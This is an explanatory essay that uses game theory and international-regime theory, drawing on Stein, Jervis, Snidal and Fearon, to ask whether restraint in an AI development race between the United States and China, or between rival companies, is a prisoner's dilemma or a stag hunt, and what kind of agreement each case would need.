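# Coordination, collaboration and assurance: is restraint in the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

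## Which games are used to describe restraint in an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between the states that host them, to be first with the most capable artificial intelligence. Critics of the race, including some inside the competing companies, think the competitors are moving faster than is safe for anyone. A common explanation is that each competitor would lose too much by slowing down alone. That explanation fits two different situations studied in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would gain from an agreement to slow down, but each would gain still more by breaking it. In a stag hunt, each side would willingly keep the agreement if it could be sure the other would too. The difference affects what kind of agreement could work. The political scientist Arthur Stein opened that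 question in 1982 when he classified the problems that lead states to make joint rules.

Restraint here means holding back the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Under a pause, developers stop training more capable systems for a fixed period or until they meet some condition. Under a pace limit, they continue more slowly, for example with a compulsory wait or safety test before each large step. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would prohibit only that and leave present systems alone. The companies that train frontier models would have to hold back, but only governments can compel every company on their territory, and the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China. The simplest models therefore have two players, either two companies or these two states. Keeping a long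 pause alone sets a side back far more than keeping a short wait alone, so the form of restraint can change the game. The same two states could well be playing one game over a pace limit and another over a ban on superintelligence.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Call the players A and B, and let each choose between restraint and racing. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a value, or payoff, for A:

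- R, when both restrain themselves
- T, when A races and B restrains itself
- P, when both race
- S, when A restrains itself and B races

The letters abbreviate reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff. B has the same four payoffs with the roles reversed.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is better for a player whatever the other does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for both players, because they may both prefer another outcome that neither can reach alone.

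The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, which Oye tells in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a 1985 article on how states cooperate with no government above them. The authorities can prove only a minor charge. If both suspects keep silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the silent one gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences.

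Ranked from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If AI developer B restrains itself, developer A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so racing is its dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Mutual restraint is unstable because either developer can move from 3 to 4 by racing.

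Swapping the two highest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives a stag hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so A restrains itself. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so A races. Neither choice is dominant, because the better one depends on what B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, because a player that switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 2 to 1 in the second. Both players prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing.

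Three other games turn up in the same discussions.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T, R > P and P > S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One races and the other restrains itself |
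| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

In chicken, two drivers steer at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a collision is the worst result for both. An AI race has this form if each side would rather lose it than see two reckless projects run to the end. In deadlock, no bargain is possible because both sides prefer competition to mutual restraint. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. Two states would be in deadlock over AI if each expected so much from the technology, or feared it so little, that it would rather compete than have both stop. In harmony, each side prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. Oye illustrates this with the economist who thinks free trade is best for a country regardless of its trading partners' policies.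 Similarly, a developer that saw its own next system as the chief danger to itself would prefer restraint whatever its rivals did.

Writers sometimes define harmony differently. Oye's test is whether a player would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, which is S > T in the notation used here. The table instead uses dominance, meaning that restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does. If R > T > S > P, the game is harmony by the table's test but not by Oye's, because restraint is dominant but T is above S.

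Bruns (2018), in a paper on how communities govern shared resources, turns one of these games into another by swapping the ranks of two outcomes. Swapping T and R in a prisoner's dilemma produces a stag hunt, and swapping P and S as well produces a game of harmony. Swapping only R and P in the original dilemma produces deadlock. A modest change in what a government believes about the dangers of AI, or about the rewards of winning, could therefore put it in a different game.

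### From Rousseau's hunters to rival states

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's discourse on the origin of inequality, written in the 1750s. Rousseau imagined early humans who had hardly any language and cooperated only when an immediate need drove them to it. To catch a deer, each man had to stay at his post. But if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he chased and caught it, with little thought for the companions who lost their dinner as a result. Rousseau's hunter leaves his post because he does not look ahead, even to the next day, and not because he distrusts the others.

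Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, added the distrust when he retold the story in 1959. In his version there are five hungry men, and a hunter who would let the hare go has to consider that the man beside him might not. Waltz wanted to explain why states with no authority above them fail to secure things they all want. As Oye points out, Rousseau had used the same hunt to show that early humans could cooperate, if only for as long as the need lasted. In Waltz's version, a fifth of a stag satisfies one man's hunger, and so does a hare. At least for that evening, the payoff for cooperating together (R) therefore equals the payoff for defecting while the others cooperate (T), which puts the story on the boundary between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

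Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguished an "isolation paradox" from an "assurance problem" while studying how much a society should save for the future. The second name is the source of "assurance game", still a common term for the stag hunt. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, sets out the contrast for a large population in which each person either follows a rule or departs from it. In both of Sen's games, a person does better by departing from the rule as long as some of the others depart from it. The games differ only when everyone else complies, where a person still does better by departing in the isolation paradox, which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but does better by complying in the assurance problem. With two players, this difference is the comparison between T and R. Even in the assurance problem, compliance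 is the best reply only when all the others comply (or almost all, in Hammond's very large population), so in a small group one unreliable member is enough to give the others a reason to depart.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the stag hunt to armaments and resolved an ambiguity in Waltz's version by specifying that the hunter prefers stag to rabbit. For states, the best outcome is that all cooperate and disarm. The second best is being armed while others are disarmed, the third is an arms race, and the worst is being disarmed while others are armed. Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter might still give up the stag. Another hunter may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may suspect a third member of the party. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because a hunter who learns that the others doubt him has more reason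 to doubt them.

Jervis thought that cooperation is harder for states than for hunters, for three reasons. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors. A state may seek land or resources abroad only to protect what it already has. And many steps that make one state safer make others less safe, which is the security dilemma of his title. Seven years later, Oye compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. He judged cooperation least likely in the prisoner's dilemma, but he did not call it assured in the stag hunt, where it depends on each hunter's belief that all the others will stay.

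### Why the comparison between T and R matters

Jervis distinguishes the two games by the players' motives for defecting. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has both an offensive motive, to gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates (T > R), and a defensive one, to avoid being exploited by a partner who defects (P > S). A player in a stag hunt has only the defensive motive. Two developers who say that they race because the other might be racing are describing P > S, which holds in both games. They have not said what they would do if they knew that the other had stopped.

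That question is easy to overlook. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways towards Seistan, a region on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered three cases. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum concluded in favour of building without mentioning the fourth case, in which neither country built, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. In the notation of this section, the army had estimated T, S and P but not R, so its reasoning could not show whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

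Trust can make restraint the better choice for A in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The calculation treats the numbers used earlier as amounts rather than ranks, and p is the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. In the stag hunt, restraint gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages are 3p + 1(1 − p) for restraint and 4p + 2(1 − p) for racing. Racing is ahead by exactly 1 at every value of p, so A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain itself.

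Even a stag hunt may require considerable trust. Jervis observes that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he much prefers venison and trusts his companions deeply. If S falls from 1 to −5 in the example, A must be more than seven-eighths sure that B will show restraint before restraint is the better choice. Mutual racing is then the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that racing is the safer choice for a player who is quite unsure what the other side will do. By contrast, Jervis argues, a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

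The two games therefore require different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma the parties need protection against cheating, which means obligations precise enough that a breach is recognisable, a way to detect breaches, and a response that removes the gain from cheating. Goodwill cannot replace these protections, because the temptation to cheat remains even when goodwill is complete. Repeated dealings can help, because a party that cheats risks losing future cooperation. But Oye adds the condition that one round must not greatly alter the payoffs of the next. A surprise attack that changes what both sides can do afterwards does not meet this condition, and a developer that expects one burst of racing to settle the contest for good is in a similar position.

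In a stag hunt, each party must be confident that the other prefers mutual restraint, that the other knows it shares this preference, and that neither will defect out of fear. Inspections can help here too, but mainly as evidence that the other side is still cooperating. A government that relies on reassurance in a prisoner's dilemma may end up with S. In a stag hunt, a government that suspects every partner of cheating may lose cooperation it could have had, through the spiral of voiced suspicion that Jervis describes.

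An observer also cannot tell from the players' behaviour which game they are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. Oye repeats a warning by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that scholars too readily choose games in which cooperation is desirable but difficult. Someone who sees a conflict should first ask whether the parties have any common interest at all. For AI, that means establishing that both sides rank mutual restraint (R) above mutual racing (P) before arguing about whether they rank it above racing while the other side holds back (T).

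## What did Stein mean by dilemmas of common interests and common aversions?

In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), Arthur Stein tried to explain why self-interested states submit to joint rules. Neither of the main schools of international relations had a good answer. Realists started from the absence of any authority above states and held that international institutions do not change what states do. Liberals held that self-interested exchange leads to good results without such institutions, much as a free market does. Stein kept the assumption of independent, self-interested states and looked for situations in which they would do better by giving up independent choice. He found two, which he called dilemmas of common interests and dilemmas of common aversions. He reprinted the argument with few changes in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990).

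Stein calls the joint rules a "regime". A regime exists when a pattern in states' behaviour results from joint rather than independent decisions. *Theories of international regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) describes looser uses of the word. Puchala and Hopkins saw a regime behind any regular behaviour, and Krasner's influential definition covers the principles, norms, rules and procedures, explicit or implicit, on which the parties' expectations converge. A stricter definition admits only explicit agreements among several states. Stein's definition depends on how states reach their decisions, so a convention with no organisation behind it can be a regime, while a large organisation may not be one. He excludes the United Nations because membership alone does not constrain what a state decides.

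By this test an arms race is not a regime, although each side reacts to the other's last move. An agreement that lets both sides add weapons at a limited rate is a regime, and Stein observes that most arms control agreements had been of this kind. Similarly, two AI developers that respond to each other's releases are deciding independently, and so are two that each test their systems for their own reasons. If they agreed to limit their pace, they would be in a regime, even though both would go on building more capable systems.

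### Three cases that need no regime

In the simplest case, harmony, each side has a dominant strategy, and when both follow theirs they get the outcome both like best. Stein's examples are barter and some foreign aid, such as disaster relief.

In another case both sides again have dominant strategies, but one gets its best outcome and the other its second worst. Stein gives the example of voluntary export restraint, in which a country limits its own sales abroad. The satisfied side has no reason to negotiate a different arrangement, and the aggrieved side would only hurt itself by changing its choice. An AI race could take this form. Suppose developer A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1), while developer B thinks its own next system so dangerous that it prefers restraint whatever A does (R = 4, T = 3, S = 2, P = 1). A races and gets 4, while B holds back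 and gets 2. A already has its best outcome, so B has nothing to offer that would make it stop.

The third case is the assurance game, or stag hunt. Stein recognises that both players may end up racing. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), racing yields at least 2 but restraint can yield 1, so two players who each want above all to avoid their worst outcome will both race. He still concludes that players in this game need no regime. He argues that if each knows the other's preferences, they will converge on the outcome both like best, even though they decide separately.

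Stein's example is the extradition of criminals. In the early nineteenth century, states began to pass laws listing the offences for which they would hand over a fugitive. Some were satisfied with an informal assurance that the other state would do the same. Others wanted a treaty, because a foreign government might place political limits on extradition, which made its behaviour hard to predict. Such treaties, Stein writes, "provide only assurances and nothing more". A state that expects reciprocity already wants to comply, so the treaty does not have to remove a temptation to cheat.

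A footnote in *Coordination and collaboration* qualifies this slightly. If "regime" covers any device that helps expectations converge, extradition treaties could count as "assurance regimes", whose only function is to supply information about what the other side wants. Stein also disagrees with the social theorist Jon Elster about whether the good outcome is accessible to players deciding alone. Elster thought it was not, but still expected them to converge on it because it is stable. Stein thought it was, because each player can predict that the other will aim for it.

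Extradition is a mild test of that prediction. A state that hands over a fugitive and later meets a refusal has lost little, so it needs only moderate confidence in its partner. But the confidence a player needs rises as S falls. In a stag hunt, a government that expects to lose its military position if it alone shows restraint needs much more confidence than one waiting for a fugitive. Even knowing the other side's preferences fairly well might not give it enough.

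### Common interests

A dilemma of common interests arises when independent decisions lead to an equilibrium that everyone involved likes less than another available outcome. Economists call such an equilibrium Pareto-deficient. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

Stein's main economic example is trade. All countries would be richer if goods moved freely, but each can improve its position by putting up barriers if the others don't respond. They do respond, because barriers are the better choice for them too. In the 1930s this depressed trade and incomes everywhere, and the trade rules written after the Second World War were meant to prevent a repeat. In an old account of why governments exist, individuals in a state of nature face the same problem. Each gains by taking advantage of the others, so they agree to be coerced together. States have made no such general bargain, and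 instead build regimes for particular problems.

A dilemma for the players may not be a problem for everyone else. Stein points out that a few large firms in one industry are in a prisoner's dilemma when they compete on price, because each would make more profit if they colluded. Their customers, however, prefer the competition. Like colluding firms, two AI companies that agreed to slow down would be solving their own dilemma. Whether the public also gained would depend on whether their race had been producing cheaper and better products, danger, or both.

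In a two-player game with two choices each, the prisoner's dilemma is the only case in which both players have dominant strategies and the equilibrium is still bad for both. In a footnote, *Coordination and collaboration* also includes dilemmas of common interests in which only one player has a dominant strategy. Suppose A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and B has those of a stag hunt. A races whatever B does. B knows this and races too, so each gets 2, although mutual restraint would give A 3 and B 4. Only A has to give up the choice it would make independently, while B just needs to be sure that A has done so. Stein expects a regime for such a pair to require different things of the two sides.

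This matters for the AI race because two governments may rank the outcomes differently, one as in a prisoner's dilemma and the other as in a stag hunt. If even one of them prefers T to R, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, and the pair faces a dilemma of common interests even if the other government would keep its word.

### Why dread of ruin does not settle the matter

The tragedy of the commons is the story of a pasture open to all, which the herders ruin because each grazes as many animals as he likes. It looks like a case in which everyone wants to avoid the same disaster. Stein rejects that reading. In his account, a herder ranks the outcomes as follows:

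1. He uses the pasture freely and the others hold back (T).
2. All hold back (R).
3. All use it freely, even if that destroys it (P).
4. He holds back and the others do not (S).

The herder ranks the outcomes as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does. The ruin of the pasture is bad for him, but his worst outcome is to hold back alone. The pasture then either survives for the others or is ruined anyway, and in both cases he would rather have taken his share of the grass.

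The same argument applies to fear of an AI catastrophe, which lowers P, the value of mutual racing. If one reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, the fear also lowers S, the value of holding back alone, because the side that holds back suffers the same disaster and has given up the benefits that came before it. P can then stay above S, however low both fall. The game becomes chicken only if one side's restraint makes the disaster so much less likely that S rises above P. Whether it is a stag hunt depends on T, the value of racing alone. A side that expects its own racing to cause the catastrophe, even with no rival, may well prefer R, the value of mutual restraint, to T. Two governments that both fear a catastrophe can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken, depending on whose racing they think is dangerous.

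Stein's ranking for the commons conflicts with Runge's (1981) *Common Property Externalities*, which had argued a year earlier that the tragedy of the commons is an assurance problem, not a prisoner's dilemma. On a shared pasture, the costs and benefits of one herder's choice depend on what the others do, so Runge held that no choice is dominant and that the herder's difficulty is uncertainty about what the others will do. Rules that the group devises for itself can reduce this uncertainty and align expectations, and private ownership is only one such rule.

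Stein thinks that a herder who knew everyone else was holding back would still add animals, whereas in an assurance problem he would hold back too. Stein gives no evidence from actual herds for his ranking of outcomes, and the answer could easily differ between pastures. It might depend on how soon overgrazing hurts the herder who does it.

### Common aversions

In a dilemma of common aversions, the players agree on an outcome they want to avoid, but do not agree on a single outcome they like best. Neither has a dominant strategy, and there is more than one equilibrium. If they choose separately, they may end up with the outcome they both want to avoid.

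In the easier version, the parties are indifferent between the acceptable outcomes. Two drivers approaching each other can both keep right or both keep left, and neither cares which. They only need a way to settle on the same side, and an arbitrary custom is enough.

In the harder version of a dilemma of common aversions, the actors disagree about the alternatives to the outcome they all want to avoid. Stein imagines two cars that reach a crossing at the same moment. Both drivers want most of all to avoid a collision, and neither wants both cars to sit waiting, but each would like to go first. A rule can give priority based on who the drivers are, for example by letting Cadillacs go ahead of Volkswagens. The same party then tends to win every time, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". A rule can instead depend on the situation, such as giving priority to the car on the right,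 so that each driver wins some of the time.

The crossing resembles chicken, but the two games differ in how much players value both holding back. The table shows how A ranks the outcomes in each game, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Crossing | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits (T) | 4 | 4 |
| Both wait (R) | 2 | 3 |
| A waits, B goes (S) | 3 | 2 |
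| Both go (P) | 1 | 1 |

At the crossing, each driver would rather let the other go first than have nobody move, so an agreement that both should wait would be pointless. In chicken, both holding back is the second-best outcome for each player. It is not an equilibrium, because either player could then do better by going ahead, but it is a reasonable compromise. *Coordination and collaboration* therefore allows two remedies for chicken. The players can coordinate on one of the equilibria by settling who yields, or they can both agree to hold back, which requires protection against cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Stein's example of the second remedy is no-fault insurance.

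Stein acknowledges that the philosopher David Lewis, whose book on conventions he draws on, would not have called chicken a coordination problem. Lewis required an equilibrium in which no player could make anyone better off by changing their own move alone. The crossing meets this condition, because if the driver who is going first stops instead, both drivers are worse off. Chicken doesn't meet it, since the other player gains when the one pressing ahead gives way.

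If an AI race is a game of chicken, the parties could agree to let one project go ahead while the others stand down, or they could agree to all hold back and check on each other. The first agreement would be easier to keep, but the parties would have to agree on whose project goes ahead.

### What each remedy has to contain

Stein calls the remedy for dilemmas of common interests "collaboration". It provides the protection against cheating that is needed in a prisoner's dilemma. The regime has to be somewhat formal, because it must define cheating and each party must be confident that it can spot a breach at once.

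His example is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, since each side arms although both would prefer mutual disarmament (a standard view that he challenges in a later chapter). After signing a treaty, each side must still decide whether to comply, and that decision is a prisoner's dilemma too. This is why arms control agreements explicitly define violations and include procedures for verification. Countries that shared out the coffee market under the International Coffee Agreement could also each gain by departing from the arrangement, so the agreement had extensive enforcement provisions and an elaborate organisation to monitor compliance.

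Coordination, the remedy for common aversions, needs much less than collaboration. The parties only have to avoid certain outcomes, and a convention can be enough. Western European railways, for example, adopted a common track gauge. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, every flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not speak the local language. A Mexican pilot and a controller in Madrid may still speak Spanish, but the rule means that no pilot has to rely on luck to find a common language. Stein adds that some shared standards, perhaps including the common calendar, may reflect simple harmony rather than the solution to a dilemma.

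Much of the technical side of AI governance could involve dilemmas of common aversions. Two governments that both wanted a common format for reporting AI accidents, but each preferred its own, would be like the drivers at the crossing. They might argue for a long time over which format to use, but once one was in use, neither would have much reason to depart from it secretly. An agreement to restrain AI development would fit this pattern only if neither side could gain by breaking it.

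In a collaboration regime, a cheat hopes that nobody notices. Stein describes defection from a coordination regime as a public attempt, made at some loss to the defector, to force a different outcome. The defector needs the others to notice because it wants to push them towards the equilibrium it prefers, and it will usually threaten first and defect only if they refuse to give way. Coordination becomes harder the more the parties disagree about which equilibrium to choose. Snidal (1985) took up this difficulty in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, when he extended the contrast beyond two players with two choices.

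Stein says a convention is self-enforcing once the parties have settled on it. A driver who switches to the wrong side of the road, for example, suffers immediately from his own act. The economist Lester Telser had used "self-enforcing" more broadly, for any arrangement that a party keeps because it expects a breach to bring future costs, including retaliation by the others. Stein does not count an agreement that depends on retaliation as self-enforcing. He also doubted that states could rely on repeated dealings to keep them out of a prisoner's dilemma.

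By the narrow definition, mutual restraint in a stag hunt is self-enforcing because a player that starts to race alone lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3. This describes a developer that holds back because it fears its own system. If a developer would happily race alone and holds back only because its rival would soon race too, its restraint depends on the rival's response and would be self-enforcing only in Telser's sense.

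### Where the stag hunt belongs

The stag hunt is not a dilemma of common aversions, because both players like the same outcome best. Whether it is a dilemma of common interests depends on how strictly one reads Stein's definition. He first describes that dilemma as one in which independent decisions lead to a deficient equilibrium, which can happen in a stag hunt if both players are cautious. When he discusses remedies, he specifies that the deficient outcome must be the only equilibrium. The stag hunt does not meet this stricter definition, because the outcome everyone wants is also an equilibrium.

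The exclusion follows from Stein's definitions, but it means his scheme barely covers a stag hunt that is going badly. Two players who are both stuck racing need assurance that the other will stop too, and an agreement on who goes first wouldn't help them. Stein addresses this need only in a footnote and in his discussion of extradition treaties.

### How a problem changes type

The rules for radio broadcasting show that a problem can move from one category to another. International meetings divided the radio spectrum among different uses. Countries could then broadcast on any suitable frequency that was free, as long as they registered it with an international board. The first to claim a frequency kept it and others looked elsewhere, because two stations on one frequency would spoil each other's signal. The Soviet Union searched the shortwave band for unused frequencies to broadcast propaganda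 on, and nobody challenged the practice.

First come, first served worked while there was room. As the number of states grew, the band became crowded, and newer states found that earlier arrivals had taken the frequencies they needed. Stein writes that for some of them the worst outcome was now to be off the air. They preferred a jammed frequency to none, in the hope that the other broadcaster would give up. In the notation used here, S had fallen below P. The problem of common aversions had become one of common interests, and these states began to demand a planned allocation instead. A government that came to see life without frontier AI as worse than a dangerous race would have changed its ranking in the same way.

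New knowledge can also change preferences. In the mid-nineteenth century, countries had widely differing quarantine rules, and governments used them against their rivals, since nobody could show which rules prevented disease. Researchers then identified the microbes behind diseases such as cholera, and found that mosquitoes carry yellow fever and rat fleas carry plague. This allowed states to agree on common rules. Stein argues that technology can change preferences too. If only defensive weapons existed, a state could not use its arms to exploit an unarmed neighbour, so arming would no longer be a dominant strategy and no arms regime would be needed. Firm evidence about the dangers of AI could also change the game, though how would depend on what the evidence showed.

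Stein gives several reasons why regimes may survive a shift in the interests behind them. Governments reconsider their interests only from time to time, and a dismantled regime is hard to rebuild if they need it again. Breaking with an established practice may also damage a state's reputation. He adds a reason that applies especially to collaboration, in which leaders have to trust one another not to take a gain that is open to all of them. Leaders who have built that trust may come to want their foreign counterparts to stay in office.

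## How does the distinction hold up with many states, unequal power and hard bargaining?

Stein compared two states with two choices each. Real negotiations often involve many states of unequal power, which meet repeatedly and can choose among many possible terms. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Duncan Snidal objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation and proposed the coordination game as a supplement. He compared the two games as he varied the number of strategies, repetitions and players and the distribution of power. He concluded that the two problems lead to regimes that differ in institutionalisation, stability, adaptability and the role of a dominant state.

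### Adding strategies, repetitions, players and power

Governments can usually choose a pace between stopping AI development and racing flat out. Suppose each of two states picks a pace from 0 to 10. Each step of a state's own pace raises its payoff by 2, and each step of the other's pace lowers it by 3. Each state gains by going faster whatever the other does, so both choose 10 and end up with −10 each. If both stopped, they would each get 0. But both would also do better than in the race under a treaty that has B stop and lets A continue at a pace of 2, which gives A 4 and B −6. With more than two strategies, players in a prisoner's dilemma therefore have to settle which agreement to make as well as how to keep it. They also have to guard against small breaches, which are harder to notice than a full return to racing.

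In a coordination game, extra strategies help the players agree if some of them are compromises. For example, two governments that prefer different formats for reporting AI accidents might combine them. Some coordination games have no workable compromise, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

Repetition helps most in a prisoner's dilemma, because a coordination regime hardly needs the threat of lost future cooperation. But a longer future also makes the choice of convention matter more, since the state that likes it less has to live with it for longer. Fearon (1998) makes this problem the centre of his argument in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, and notes that Snidal had seen it but expected the general stability of coordination to outweigh it.

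Extra players usually make a prisoner's dilemma worse. Cheating is harder to spot among fifty states than between two, and a state that responds by abandoning the agreement also punishes the forty-eight that kept it. In a coordination game, by contrast, the more parties follow a convention, the more each loses by leaving it. This makes the regime stable but slow to adapt, because a state that finds a better standard gains little by adopting it alone. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, similarly argued that multilateral institutions can be a workable and efficient answer to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. One likely reason is that multilateral rules treat all members alike, while punishing a cheat means singling out one member.

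Cooperation in a stag hunt also gets harder as the number of players grows. In the earlier example, a player restrained itself if it was more than half sure that its partner would. Suppose it now needs all of its partners to hold back, and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. With six partners, the chance that all hold back is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, so the player restrains itself. With seven, the chance falls to 48%, so it races.

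A dominant state can use its power differently in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can punish cheats or pay others to comply. In a coordination game, it may only have to adopt the convention it likes best and wait for the others to follow. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) discusses the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that strong regimes develop when one state is dominant and collapse when power fragments. He objects that the theory cannot explain why regimes change later than the balance of power behind them. Such a lag is unsurprising for a coordination regime, because a convention can outlast the dominance of the state that imposed it. A regime that relied on one state to punish cheats is in more danger when that state declines. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane still thought that states could cooperate without a dominant power, and that regimes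 made it easier.

### Assurance and suasion

Stein said that an assurance game, or stag hunt, needs no regime. Martin and the German political scientist Michael Zürn disagreed. They treated assurance as a separate type of situation alongside coordination and collaboration, and added a fourth, which Martin called suasion and Zürn called a Rambo game. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), a review of research on regimes, summarises both typologies.

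In an assurance game, cooperation can fail if one side wrongly believes that the other has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, or doubts that the other will act rationally on the issue. A regime helps by making communication easier. Zürn's example is the set of arrangements the United States and the Soviet Union used to try to prevent a war that neither intended. Neither could see clearly what the other was doing, so each needed information to be sure that the other was not about to defect. Far more was at stake than in extradition, and the two states did build a regime, which counts against Stein's view that they could manage without one.

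Suasion is the lopsided case, such as voluntary export restraint, that leaves one side satisfied and the other aggrieved. Stein thought the aggrieved side could do nothing about it, but Martin and Zürn thought it could make threats or promises on other issues. During the Cold War, the United States wanted its allies to stop selling advanced technology to the Eastern bloc. At first the embargo depended almost entirely on restricting American exports, so the smaller allies could keep trading without ruining it. The United States won their cooperation by linking export controls to Marshall Plan aid. The allies were still tempted to sell, so such a regime also needs monitoring. A government that would hold back on AI even if its rival raced would be the aggrieved side, and it too would need something to offer or threaten on another issue.

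Zürn ranked the four situations by how readily states form regimes in them, with assurance the easiest, followed by coordination, collaboration and suasion. Bernhard Zangl reached a similar ranking by asking which further problems each situation creates. The table lists the situations in that order.

| Situation | Need to monitor | Need to punish breaches | Conflict over who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|
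| Assurance | No | No | No |
| Coordination | No | No | Yes |
| Collaboration | Yes | Yes | Less intense than in suasion |
| Suasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Applying the ranking directly to two hostile states could be misleading. Zürn also listed seven secondary conditions, including the number of actors, how often they deal with one another and their overall relationship. He expected a competitive relationship to hinder regimes in assurance and coordination situations, but not in collaboration or suasion. This makes sense, since parties to a collaboration regime do not rely on goodwill. He expected unequal resources to matter in every situation except assurance. If the United States and China are in a stag hunt over AI, Zürn's scheme therefore implies that their hostility is a larger obstacle than the gap between their capabilities.

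A research team in Tübingen studied thirteen issues, most of them between East and West before 1989. They included conventional forces in Europe, trade between the two Germanies and pollution of the Baltic Sea. The type of situation was a good explanation of when regimes formed, even when compared with rival explanations. However, states eventually built a regime on all thirteen issues, so we can learn little from the study about problems that states never solve.

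### Fearon's objection

Before states can keep an agreement they have to decide what it says. Fearon thinks that Stein and Snidal obscured this by sorting problems into coordination or collaboration. States can nearly always write a treaty on arms, trade or the environment in many ways, and they will disagree about some of them. Most treaties then leave each party some reason to cheat. The same negotiation therefore tends to involve a coordination problem first and a prisoner's dilemma afterwards. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1997), in *Regimes as Links Between States*, likewise say that cooperation is difficult because partners may exploit one another and because they disagree over the details.

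Fearon adds that a grid of two choices for each side represents bargaining poorly. Bargaining takes time, and each side makes offers or holds out for concessions without knowing for certain the least that the other would accept. He also observes that analysts who ask which game a case resembles argue mostly about the states' preferences, which they can't settle using the theory.

His model has two linked stages. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals, one better for state 1 and the other better for state 2. Each decides how long to hold out, and both suffer from having no agreement until one gives in. In the second stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. A state that cheats gets the temptation payoff T until the other side notices, after which both defect for good.

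Three quantities determine whether a deal can last in the second stage. The first is the detection lag d, the time between a breach and the other side's response. The second is the discount rate r, which is higher the less a state cares about the future. The third is the state's share of the benefits, which is its payoff R from mutual compliance. In the notation used earlier, a state will comply if

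r × d ≤ ln[(T − P) / (T − R)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that cooperation produces benefits worth 1 a year for the two states to divide, that cheating yields T = 10 a year while it lasts, and that having no agreement costs each state 1 a year (P = −1). Both states discount the future at 10% a year. An even split, with R = 0.5 for each, survives a detection lag of almost 18 months. If one state gets 0.9 and the other 0.1, the state with the smaller share complies only if the lag is under 13 months. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the disadvantaged side has less to lose by cheating.

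If the states care more about the future, enforcement becomes easier. At a discount rate of 5%, the lopsided deal can be enforced with a detection lag of just over two years. But the states also have more reason to hold out for the better deal, because they value its later benefits more and mind delay less. Suppose each is holding out for the deal that gives it 0.9 instead of 0.1. In the equilibria that involve delay, neither knows when the other will give in, and each is always indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If neither concedes at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected wait of 3.6 years at a discount rate of 10% and 7.3 years at 5%. Halving the discount rate therefore doubles both the longest detection lag at which the deal can be enforced and the expected delay before agreement.

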